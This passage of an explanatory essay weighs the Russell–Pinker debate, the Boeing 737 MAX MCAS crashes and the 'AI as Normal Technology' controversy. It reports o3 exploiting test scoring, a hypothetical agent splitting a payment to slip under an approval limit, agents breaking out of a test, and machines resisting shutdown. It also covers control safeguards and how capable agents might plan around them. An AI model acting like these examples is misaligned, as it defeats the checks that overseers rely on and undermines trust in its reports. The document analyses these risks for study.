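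He could reply that designers will simply give the machine the goal of doing what people mean. That is a reasonable plan, and roughly what the developers of today's AI assistants attempt. But then the machine's good behaviour depends on the designers succeeding, however intelligent the machine is.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's general-purpose model o3 had exploited the scoring of several programming tasks instead of solving them. When METR asked the model whether such a solution matched what the user had wanted, it said no. This fits Russell's distinction better than Pinker's prediction. The evidence is limited, because a model can recognise a bad solution when asked about it without having considered the question while working, and because cheating on a test does not show that a model would resist an engineer.

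In the Future of Life Institute debate, Pinker also objected that real engineers never give a machine only one goal. A car, for example, has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. Russell called this "a complete red herring" because several goals still amount to one ranking of possible futures, and that ranking can leave things out however many goals go into it. He said nobody listing human values thinks to include the colour of the sky, but people would be very upset if a machine changed it to orange with pink stripes.

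Russell is right about the mathematics, but Pinker has a practical point. In the table above, adding one term for danger would move the program's choice from 180 km/h to 90 and remove most of the harm. Russell accepts that with enough added considerations the airport car comes to drive roughly like a skilled person in a bit of a hurry. Whether omissions are disastrous depends on what the machine can affect. A car's objective can leave out the colour of the sky, for example, because the car can't change it.

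In the debate, Pinker also disputed the claim that any intelligent system must protect itself. He pointed out that his iPhone does not resist when he drops it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings. The iPhone is not evidence against the claim, since it does not choose actions by forecasting their results. The bee does show that self-preservation is not inevitable, because it serves the colony at the cost of its own life. This is consistent with Russell's argument, since the bee's death serves its goal. The coffee machine avoids being switched off because that would defeat its goal, and a machine that could achieve its purpose by shutting itself down would do so.

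### Both sides cite the record of engineering

Pinker also argues that AI is "like any other technology", which people develop in small steps, test before use and keep adjusting. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He credits this to governments and engineers who learned from accident statistics, and complains that people who predict AI disaster write as if the decline had never happened.

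Russell answers that the culture of safety consists of people pointing out how things might fail. He writes that saying nobody need mention a danger because the culture of safety will deal with it is like saying nobody need call an ambulance because someone will call an ambulance. That is a good reply to anyone who wants critics to keep quiet, but it doesn't rebut the statistics. Pinker can accept that warnings are part of how safety improves and still expect them to work.

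The two also disagreed about nuclear power. Both accept that the industry shrank after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Russell thinks this shows the danger of neglecting risks, because the industry insisted that it understood safety, accidents followed, and the public lost the benefits. He adds that Japan's industry was neither unsophisticated nor careless, and Fukushima still happened. Pinker thinks the decline shows the harm done by exaggerated fear. In the Future of Life Institute debate he said that Three Mile Island killed nobody, that the deaths at Fukushima came from a botched evacuation, and that abandoning nuclear power has made climate change harder to solve. The accidents alone cannot settle the disagreement, because Russell is concerned with the industry's failure to predict them and Pinker with how many people they killed.

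Both sides also cite the 2010 Flash Crash. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think AI is a normal technology, point to the new trading curbs that followed it. Russell cites it as an example of the danger of handing decisions to machines, and writes that the only solution was to shut down the exchange. But an automatic five-second pause in one futures market was enough for prices there to steady and begin to recover, so the episode supports the use of circuit breakers more than his account suggests.

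The remaining disagreement is mainly about testing. Russell told Pinker that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed a fault in its arithmetic. (He remembered a multiplication fault, but the famous one was in division.) He argued that checking an AI is much harder than checking arithmetic, because a tester would have to simulate every way the system could use the world to reach its objective. Pinker replied that if the world is too complicated for engineers to foresee what a machine will do, it is also too complicated for the machine to foresee what engineers will do. He argued that the machine would have to learn by experiment, at the speed of the physical world, and would make mistakes that people could see.

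This is Pinker's strongest argument. It rules out a machine that wins every contest from the moment someone switches it on, but not one that is better than its supervisors at a few important things, such as writing a report they will believe. It also does not help if the early mistakes are in areas nobody is watching.

Russell accepts ordinary testing where it works. He expects engineers to find most of the faults in self-driving cars in simulators, or over millions of miles with professional drivers ready to take over, and to fix the rest once the cars are on the road. With a superintelligent system that acts on the whole world, he says, there are "no simulators and no do-overs". His confidence about the cars assumes a lot of the professional drivers, who have the same job as Bainbridge's operators. Elsewhere in the book he raises a concern close to hers. He describes airlines whose computers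 book crews, plan maintenance and reroute passengers, and asks whether the staff will end up supplying information and fixing bugs without understanding how the whole thing works.

Testing on weaker systems helps only if stronger ones fail in similar ways. Pinker assumes that they will, as successive models of a car do. Bostrom's treacherous turn is a reason to doubt that assumption. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, granted that the standard model had been increasingly successful so far but expected it to become less and less workable in the real world.

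He is nevertheless more hopeful than his slogans suggest. He told Pinker that he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because "we would probably get some early warnings", and people could then find a way to make it safe or put very strong restrictions on further development. That expectation is close to Pinker's. It depends on people getting the information while they still have time to act on it, which is the condition in Wiener's sentence that Russell replaced with an ellipsis.

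## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Although the system was far simpler than the machines Stuart Russell and Steven Pinker argued about, writers have used the crashes to support the warning about literal-minded machines, the view that automation fails through ordinary engineering mistakes, and the claim that machines already override the people in charge of them.

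### How MCAS worked

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its wing and the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. At high angles of attack the 737 MAX handled differently from earlier 737s, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS lowered the nose in those conditions by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots call the stabilizer's setting the trim, and a scale in the cockpit shows it from 0 to 17 units, with lower numbers meaning more nose-down.

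According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, the MCAS software activated when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold that depended on speed. It moved the stabilizer nose-down for up to about ten seconds. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control column, but if the measured angle was still above the threshold five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again. Boeing had assumed that pilots would use the switches to fully retrim the aircraft each time.

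The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors and two flight control computers, and each computer read the sensor on its own side. Only one computer ran MCAS on any given flight, so MCAS depended on a single sensor.

A faulty sensor could make MCAS lower the nose repeatedly. Suppose the threshold is 14 degrees (an invented figure) and the sensor reads 21 degrees too high, as it did on the Lion Air aircraft. At a true angle of 3 degrees the sensor reads 24, so MCAS lowers the nose. The true angle falls to 0, and the pilot stops the movement with the trim switch. Five seconds later the sensor still reads 21, so MCAS lowers the nose again. MCAS can keep activating this way until the true angle is below −7 degrees, because only then does the reading drop below 14.

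Boeing also removed a protection that would have helped the pilots. On the 737, pulling back on the control column normally stops the stabilizer from moving nose-down. MCAS was supposed to move it nose-down while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing changed the column switches to allow this whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back, the natural reaction to a falling nose, therefore no longer stopped the stabilizer. To stop MCAS for good, a pilot had to use one of two cutout switches beside the thrust levers, which cut power to the trim motor. The pilots could then move the stabilizer only by turning a wheel by hand.

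Before the first crash, neither the flight manuals nor the training mentioned MCAS. Most crews also lacked an alert that would have told them when the two sensors disagreed. Boeing intended the alert to be standard, but the software turned it on only for the roughly 20 per cent of airlines that had bought an optional angle-of-attack display. KNKT reports that Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020.

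### Lion Air flight 610

The Lion Air aircraft had shown intermittent speed and altitude faults for several days, and on 28 October an engineer in Denpasar replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement sensor's readings were off by 21 degrees. The required installation test should have revealed this, but the engineer did not record the results, and the photographs he gave investigators as proof were of a different aircraft.

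On that evening's flight to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew had never heard of MCAS, but they stopped it with the cutout switches and flew on to their destination. They had talked to the engineer about the sensor before leaving, which KNKT thought might have helped them identify the problem. Their written report left out the cutout switches and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall and had been on throughout the flight.

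The next morning's crew took off from Jakarta at 6.20 with 189 people on board. The stick shaker came on as the nose lifted, and the crew got warnings that the speed and altitude displays on the two sides disagreed. Two minutes into the flight they retracted the flaps, and the stabilizer moved nose-down for ten seconds, from 6.1 units to 3.8. The captain trimmed it back up and the crew extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS off until they retracted them again.

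MCAS then activated about 20 times in five minutes, and the captain countered it each time. Once, it moved the trim from 6.19 units to 4.67 in six seconds, and he had to use the trim switch for eight seconds to bring it back to 6.27. Meanwhile, the first officer was looking through a checklist for unreliable airspeed, and air traffic control, which did not treat a flight control problem as an emergency, kept giving the crew new headings.

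The captain then asked the first officer to take over, but did not mention that he had been trimming the nose up after every activation. MCAS moved the stabilizer for another eight seconds, and the first officer trimmed the nose up for one second in response. Over the following minute the trim fell from 5.4 units to 0.3, while he pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds (about 47 kilograms) of force. The aircraft hit the sea about 11 minutes after takeoff.

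### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

After the first crash, Boeing and the US regulator told airlines what to do if the stabilizer kept moving nose-down, and the aircraft stayed in service. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi the following March with 157 people on board. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) records that shortly after liftoff the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in less than a second, while the right sensor's never went above 15.3.

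Once the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for nine seconds, to 2.1 units. The captain pulled back with more than 90 pounds of force and trimmed nose-up with the switches. Five seconds after he stopped trimming, MCAS activated again. Soon afterwards it issued a third command, but the stabilizer did not move.

Dekker and Woods (2024) explain the crew's predicament in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (*Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*). Under the new procedure, pilots had to cut power to the electric trim and turn the trim wheel by hand. At the aircraft's speed, the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. Their only other way to raise the nose was to switch the electric trim back on, which also switched MCAS back on. MCAS activated a fourth time about five seconds after the pilots' last trim input and moved the stabilizer from 2.3 units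 to 1. Within about 20 seconds the aircraft was descending at more than 33,000 feet a minute.

The official investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the pilots' actions. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reports that the Ethiopian bureau gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS because of the false sensor reading. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought the bureau had paid too little attention to human performance. When the bureau left the NTSB's comments out of its report, the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself. The Indonesian investigators had blamed design flaws, inadequate training and poor maintenance, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019).

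### Wiener's warning and a false reading

Sidney Dekker and David Woods present the crashes as an example of a danger Norbert Wiener pointed out in 1950. They define a literal-minded machine as one that cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the real one. It takes the right action for its model, which may be wrong for the actual situation. They call such automation wrong, strong and silent. MCAS was wrong because it acted on a false angle-of-attack reading, strong because it could move the stabilizer against the pilots' inputs, and silent because nothing in the cockpit showed them what was moving it.

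They expect the same failure wherever organisations give software authority to act on its own in changing conditions, as with medical infusion pumps and stock trading. They conclude that engineers should treat this kind of misbehaviour as a major hazard in every risk analysis and design the controls supervisors will need when it happens.

This account fits the flight recordings well, except in one detail. Dekker and Woods write that MCAS moved the stabilizer faster than pilots could counter with the electric switches. The Lion Air captain countered it for five minutes, though he had to hold the switch for longer than MCAS had been acting. The record supports a slightly different criticism, that he had to keep doing this indefinitely with no indication of why.

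The connection with Wiener is looser than they make it sound. They cite a 2006 book by Woods and Erik Hollnagel for what happens when the machine's model is wrong. Wiener's famous sentence of 1960 is about a machine with the wrong purpose, and his bottle factory ruins its owner while correctly counting every bottle. MCAS, by contrast, acted on false sensor readings.

One test for telling the two failures apart is whether perfect information would have prevented them. OpenAI's racing boat would still have circled the lagoon, because circling scored the most points, whereas MCAS would have stayed off. At one moment on the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read 18 degrees and the right one −3, and there was no reason to push the nose down at −3 degrees. The crashes are therefore strong evidence that a machine with an acceptable purpose can kill people, but hardly any evidence of how often designers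 specify the wrong purpose.

MCAS responded to a sensor's reading of the angle of attack, while Boeing cared about the real angle. MCAS could therefore be described as having the wrong purpose, but the same could be said of any control system that uses a sensor. The description would matter more if MCAS had searched for the easiest way to lower the reading, such as interfering with the sensor, which would be specification gaming. MCAS did no such search and issued a fixed kind of command.

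The crashes better fit the other half of Wiener's sentence, about machines that people cannot effectively interfere with. The Lion Air crew had about nine minutes between the first nose-down movement and the crash, a long time compared with Wiener's driver heading for a wall, but they had not been told about MCAS, the software that was pushing the nose down.

A post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI alignment, makes a similar distinction between purpose and information. *A real life example of an aligned system killing hundreds of...* argues that MCAS was aligned, in the sense that it was trying to do what people wanted, but had wrong information about the world, so solving alignment would not be enough to make AI safe.

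That conclusion is sound, but the post understates Boeing's responsibility when it calls the sensor failure a particularly unlikely scenario that wasn't exactly the designers' fault. Two sensors fed false readings to MCAS within five months, and KNKT judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate. The post does acknowledge that MCAS and its sensors together were not aligned. Dekker and Woods object to considering MCAS without its sensors, because this lets people claim that the automation did not fail.

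### Would a second sensor have been enough?

The simplest explanation of the crashes is that Boeing made a design error that engineers already knew how to avoid. The aircraft had a second sensor, which was working on both flights. Software that compared the two could not have identified the faulty one, but it could have detected the disagreement and not moved the stabilizer.

The Lion Air report supports this explanation. Even without MCAS, the false reading would have set off the stick shaker and the speed and altitude warnings. KNKT thought the crew's workload before MCAS activated was high but should have been manageable. Without MCAS, the crew would probably have had a frightening flight but landed safely.

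IEEE Spectrum's *How the Boeing 737 Max Disaster Looks to a Software Developer* blames design shortcuts meant to make a new aircraft seem like an old one. In its statement on the final Lion Air report, Boeing said it had redesigned MCAS to activate only if both sensors agreed, to activate only once in response to a false reading, and never to push harder than pilots could overcome with the control column. Boeing also added new manuals and training and promised that the conditions of the Lion Air accident would never recur.

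Only the first of these changes concerns the sensor. With the others, pilots can again overrule the system and are told that it exists, as human factors researchers would have recommended. This suggests that Boeing did not regard the missing sensor comparison as the whole problem.

Dekker and Woods accept that standard methods could have made the sensor input reliable. They argue that nobody used these methods because Boeing did not class MCAS as critical to safety, so nobody required the extra checks. In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and the company's test pilots dismissed the concern. A second sensor would have prevented these two accidents, but it would not have changed how Boeing decided which systems needed a backup. People who regard the crashes as an ordinary engineering failure can accept this, since deciding which systems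 need backups is an ordinary part of engineering.

### Did MCAS override its pilots?

A third interpretation is that MCAS was an early case of a machine resisting human control. The LessWrong user Shmi argues for it in *Boeing 737 MAX MCAS as an agent corrigibility failure*. A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down when it goes wrong. Shmi contrasts MCAS with a car's cruise control, which switches off when the driver touches the brake. MCAS started again after each correction, and in Shmi's words it "actively fought its human handlers instead of assisting them".

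Shmi is careful not to take the comparison too far. Corrigibility is defined in relation to a system's programmers, but MCAS opposed pilots, and it would probably not have resisted a software update. The post wrongly says that pilots had to disengage the autopilot to stop MCAS, which operated only when the autopilot was already off.

*What are some good examples of incorrigibility*, a later post on the forum, asked for real cases of incorrigible machines. Shmi offered MCAS again, and another user called it the best concrete example so far. It appealed partly because there were few others. Ruby, another user, had searched for about an hour without finding a clear case of an AI trying to prevent its own shutdown or modification.

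The changed column switches are the best evidence for this interpretation. Boeing knew that pilots would sometimes pull back on the column while MCAS was pushing the nose down, and it designed the switches so that pulling back would not stop MCAS. But Boeing's engineers made that choice, and it applied to one control. Pilots could always interrupt MCAS with the trim switches, and MCAS could not keep the cutout switches from working.

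Using the trim switches reset MCAS, which issued a new command five seconds later if the angle-of-attack reading was still high. This looked like persistence because pilots could not see the rule. MCAS could not have resisted correction in the way Russell fears, because it contained no information about what the pilots might do next.

### Eighteen aviation cases and Woods's talk on AI agents

Both 737 MAX crashes involved the same design, so by themselves they are weak evidence for a claim about automation in general. *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations* (2025), by Michael Rayo and colleagues, provides broader evidence by re-analysing eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. It traces how mismatches developed between what the machines were doing, what the crew understood and what was actually happening, and how people resolved them.

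Woods summarised their findings in a December 2025 talk. Automated systems can counteract a crew's attempts to recover and hide the misbehaviour of other automated systems. Safeguards can fail, and a false alarm can lead a crew to do the wrong thing. Too many alerts at once can make a crew miss the important one, and a malfunction can speed events up just when the crew needs time to work out its cause. Each of these problems has a parallel in the 737 MAX crashes.

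Another finding is that adding a duplicate part, such as a second sensor, is not always enough, because hidden connections in a complicated set of systems can make the backups fail together. Engineers can still protect against this, but they have to examine how all the systems interact.

The study also supports human supervision, since flight crews played a central role in resolving the misbehaviour by changing how the automation was set up. But its eighteen cases were investigated because something had gone wrong, so they cannot show how often automation misbehaves or prevents an accident. Woods lists false sensor data and faulty logic or algorithms as the causes. Faulty logic might include a badly chosen purpose, but neither cause requires a machine to have formed its own purpose.

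In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) applied the same ideas to AI agents. He repeated the 1950 warning and the definition of literal-mindedness from his article with Dekker. He argued that software agents will misbehave as people give them more authority, and that the consequences will grow as the agents become more capable. He accused AI developers of overestimating what their algorithms can do and underestimating how often the real world will surprise them. He also cited a finding that AI explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and machine, which fits the disappointing results of AI advice in the experiment by Shi and colleagues.

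He mainly proposes testing whether people and software agents can still work together when something disrupts their work, and not only whether each agent does its own task well. He also wants displays that show supervisors what a group of agents is about to do. Both proposals extend to many agents the remedies that he and Nadine Sarter proposed for cockpits in the 1990s.

The talk's evidence comes mostly from aviation and large computer systems. Its leading recent example is the Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025, in which a failure in one part of the company's cloud cut off many apparently unrelated services. The outage is good evidence about tightly connected software, but it does not show how an AI agent trained on human text and able to make its own plans behaves.

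Woods and alignment researchers also use the word "misbehave" differently. For Woods, an agent misbehaves when its actions do not suit the real situation, whatever the cause. Many alignment researchers would want to know whether the agent had misread the situation or had understood it and pursued something else. Better sensors and displays would help with a misreading, but much less if the agent had understood the situation.

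## "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics

David Woods thinks AI developers are likely to repeat hazards from the history of automation. In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat much the same history as a reason to expect that people will keep AI under control. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay in April 2025, two weeks after the release of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon outdo people at nearly every task. Readers have tended to treat the essay and the scenario as opposites.

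### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species that decides its own future. Their claim combines a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a recommendation that people treat AI as a tool they can and should control.

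*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan himself expects AI to automate large parts of many occupations, which would be highly abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), saying that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They kept "normal" to signal disagreement with people who treat AI as an exception to everything known about technology. They add that normal technologies often have effects nobody predicted, as cars and social media did.

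The thesis is hard to test because it is partly advice. If companies gave AI systems unchecked control of something important, the prediction would have failed, but the advice would look even stronger.

### Why they expect people to stay in control

"AI as Normal Technology" first argues that there is a long delay between inventing a method and benefiting from it. Researchers invent the method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations slowly rearrange themselves to benefit. Each stage has its own speed limit. Electric generators had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and their workers' jobs. AlphaZero learned games by playing itself for a few hours, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades of a similar cycle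 because developers could not let them learn by crashing. Although 40 per cent of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, one study estimated that it took up between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of work hours.

People could still lose control of a slow technology, so Narayanan and Kapoor also need an argument about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. The worry about AI takeover is that greater capability will give AI systems power, and that this power will then lead people to lose control. Most alignment researchers work on the second step, trying to make sure that a powerful system has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from acquiring so much power.

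"AI as Normal Technology" borrows methods for controlling AI from computer security and software engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access its task requires. Designers can also make its actions reversible, prove mathematically that critical code meets its specification, and use simple, reliable AI systems to check more capable ones. The paper places other defences outside the AI. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, so the paper treats the recipient's spam filter as a more reliable defence than the model's refusal.

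Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far surpass its supervisors, because the supervisors will have AI too. They argue that people owe their abilities mostly to their tools, and that machines beat people at chess because it rewards fast calculation, which few real-world tasks do. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

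### Accidents in one category, misalignment in another

On accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on companies' incentives to prevent them. They compare four companies that worked on self-driving cars. Waymo was the most cautious and now leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had a lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. The outcome for Tesla, they say, is still open. Narayanan and Kapoor think caution helped Waymo succeed, but four companies in one industry can't establish that.

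Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to make companies bear the cost of accidents when they could otherwise push it onto others, as happened with steamboats, mines and meatpacking. But regulation ended the races to cut corners in those industries only after they had begun, so the examples are less comforting than they sound. Narayanan and Kapoor also offer social media as a counterexample. Regulators have been slow to act on it, partly because it is far harder to trace a harm to a recommendation program than to a faulty car. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media.

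"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show that it is. The asteroid 2024 YR4 posed a speculative risk in this sense. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course or not, and further measurement settled the question. The risk of a nuclear war in the next decade is not speculative, because it depends on events that have not happened yet.

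Narayanan and Kapoor single out one design method, in which a program learns to maximise a single score over a long period. This method produced the simulated racing boat that circled for points instead of finishing the race. They agree that it often produces misaligned behaviour, but expect agents built this way to be more useless than dangerous in the open world.

The categories of accident and misalignment overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a scenario in which a minor company loses control of an AI agent that escapes and copies itself. This starts as an accident, but they classify it as misalignment, the category they consider most speculative. Their optimism about accidents therefore depends partly on counting the worst kind of accident as misalignment.

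### What the essay cites from automation research

The references in "AI as Normal Technology" are strongest on economic history, the spread of new technologies and recent AI. They include a white paper on aviation, which supports the claim that regulators held AI to existing safety standards, and lists of specification gaming by learning programs. The essay cites one work from human factors, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey of complacency and bias in people who use automation. The review seems to support the essay's case against having a person approve every decision. On system safety, the essay cites a chapter by Roel Dobbe, who applies that field to AI.

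"AI as Normal Technology" does not cite Lisanne Bainbridge, Nadine Sarter, David Woods or Nancy Leveson, a leading figure in modern system safety. It uses nuclear reactor control as an example but cites no study of reactor operators. It also treats modern factory work, in which people watch automated lines and respond to malfunctions, as a model for future jobs, though Bainbridge's paper was about that kind of work. The omission doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, since they prefer automatic limits to constant human attention, but it means that their claim about people has less support than their claim about slow adoption.

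### System safety as a criticism of alignment research

Other critics of alignment research also start from earlier machines but don't find them very reassuring. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Dobbe presented at a workshop in 2020, responds to the 2016 paper that classed failures like the racing boat's as accidents. Raji and Dobbe examined real incidents involving deployed AI and concluded that the existing vocabulary covered a range of them, but that a fuller explanation had to include the people and institutions around the system. Alignment researchers usually define a failure as a departure from what the designer intended, which excludes cases where a system works as intended but harms a patient in a hospital the designer never considered.

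Dobbe's chapter, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), draws seven lessons from Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Her best-known investigation, with Clark Turner, was of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. The manufacturer had reused software from an earlier model with a good record. The earlier model had the same kind of fault, but separate hardware guards, which the manufacturer left out of the Therac-25, had kept it from hurting anyone. Its good record was therefore evidence about the guards as much as the software. Similarly, an AI system that does well in a protected setting may not be safe to use for important work.

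Leveson treats safety as a matter of control rather than reliability. Her method of hazard analysis starts from the losses people want to avoid. Analysts then map who or what gives instructions to whom, and ask how each instruction could be unsafe. It might be missing when needed, cause harm when given, come at the wrong time, or last too long or not long enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a sepsis tool sold by the medical software company Epic as a reason for slow adoption. The tool, which is a good candidate for this kind of analysis, warned doctors that a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. An analyst who asked whether the alert could come too late would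 have had to consider what the doctor already knew, and might have found the problem before any hospital used the tool. The tool was already in wide use when outside researchers tested it. The case also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that organisations trust a system with consequential decisions only after it has been shown to work.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the system-safety critics about a good deal. Both deny that anyone can make AI safe by working on the model alone, and both want somebody to be accountable for how a system is used. They disagree about analysing risks in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risk analysis before deployment suits AI poorly because the risks are so hard to identify. They put resilience first, meaning preparations that limit the damage when something goes wrong. Leveson's approach depends on analysing hazards before anyone builds the system.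 The two positions are partly compatible, because the hazards of one hospital alarm are easier to analyse than those of AI in general.

Someone can recommend established safety methods and still think the danger is great. Dobbe describes AI's new harms as grave. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face. In the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blamed the company for neglecting basic engineering practices. The title of the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) is less soothing than it may sound, because the sociologist Charles Perrow coined "normal accident" for disasters that are bound to happen in complex, tightly connected systems.

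Leveson's method can be applied to systems with active parts. Her diagrams include pilots as controllers whose beliefs and intentions can be wrong, and she has helped adapt the method to computer security. But analysts have to think of the unsafe actions themselves, and a machine that searches for ways around a safeguard may find one they missed.

### A safeguard that an agent can plan around

Scott Alexander and his co-authors on *AI 2027* emphasize this last difficulty. Alexander wrote about it most directly in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 reply to the essay.

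In a hypothetical case, a company lets software pay its suppliers but requires a manager's approval for any payment above £10,000. The software sometimes misplaces a decimal point and tries to pay £45,000 for a £4,500 invoice, and for ten years the limit catches every such mistake. The company then replaces the software with an AI agent and tells it to clear the backlog by Friday. One genuine invoice is for £45,000 and the manager is on holiday, so the agent makes five payments of £9,000. The agent has no hidden goal; it was looking for a way to finish the job, and the limit was an obstacle. The limit's ten-year record gave no indication that this would happen, because the old software never looked for ways around obstacles.

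Narayanan and Kapoor have a good answer to this case. Dishonest clerks split invoices too, so auditors already watch for several payments just under a limit, and "AI as Normal Technology" lists financial controls among the protections that will apply to AI. Many normal safeguards already account for planning because they were designed to stop people.

Alexander's objection concerns opponents more capable than people. He borrows a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided threats into Mossad and not-Mossad. A good password protects against ordinary criminals, but nothing protects someone the Israeli intelligence service is determined to kill. Alexander compares spam filters and access limits to the good password. He thinks the only sound plan for a superintelligence is to avoid having it as an enemy. He notes that spy agencies, which do face opponents like Mossad, care a great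 deal about whether their own staff are loyal.

The comparison supports both sides, because spy agencies vet their staff and also limit what each officer knows, in case either safeguard fails. Alexander accepts that control methods are valuable while AI is close to human ability, and that they could work indefinitely if it stayed there. He disagrees with the essay mainly about how capable AI will become, and secondarily about whether safeguards work.

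Narayanan and Kapoor did not answer him point by point. They said that his reply mostly talked past them, and restated their view that control without alignment is possible and "doesn't even seem particularly hard". About two months later they signed a more cautious statement with three AI 2027 authors. According to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), all five agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems will remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations do not detect. They advised treating every AI system as possibly misaligned and not giving any system enough power to cause a catastrophe. They also agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.

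That statement fits the essay's emphasis on limiting power. It fits less well with the essay's claim that a badly behaved system would fail its early tests, since misalignment that evaluations miss will not stop anyone from giving the system more responsibility.

### Who decides that a system is ready

In "AI as Normal Technology", the paperclip robot's owners notice its behaviour and shut it down. Alexander replies that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, not the most careful ones. He cites the social network X, which in 2025 released an untested update of its chatbot Grok that began calling itself "MechaHitler". X withdrew it briefly, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions. Alexander, who is a doctor, also cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any hospital having chosen it. He thinks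 the most important users will be governments, the armed forces and AI companies, which can use their own new models as soon as they have built them. "AI as Normal Technology" explicitly leaves out military AI.

The *Guide* answers that access to a tool is not the same as dependence on it. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but much of that use was for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such second opinions sensible, because even unreliable AI can help find errors, and doctors remain liable for malpractice.

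The gap between 76 and 12 per cent is probably mainly because different doctors were asked different questions. Neither figure measures how often doctors changed a correct decision because of a chatbot, which is the evidence needed for a safety argument. But Alexander has a point about institutions, since a hospital cannot test a system on minor work first if its doctors are already using it on their phones.

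### Whether earlier machines are the right comparison

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a LessWrong post, criticizes the choice of examples: "Every prior technology has complemented cognition. This one emulates it." Electricity gave people better means to carry out their plans, but an AI agent can make some of the plans itself, possibly with little human input. The author wrote the post before seeing Alexander's reply, so their overlapping arguments are at least partly independent.

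The post also objects that gradual effects do not make a technology normal, because a slow change can still be of a new kind. It also argues against reasoning from continuity. If false alarms about past technologies are a reason to expect no break this time, the same reasoning would have ruled out every real break in history. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) makes a different objection to the comparison with electricity and the internet, calling AI "far more unknowable".

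Narayanan and Kapoor assume that well-established patterns hold for AI until there is specific evidence that they do not, without claiming that no technology could break them. In the *Guide* they add that they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They argue that many limits on AI lie outside it, in laws, organisations and the time that experiments take, and that a system cannot remove these by improving its own design. Planning does not speed up a drug trial much, but it might help an agent trying to get round a regulator, and examples from electricity provide no evidence about that.

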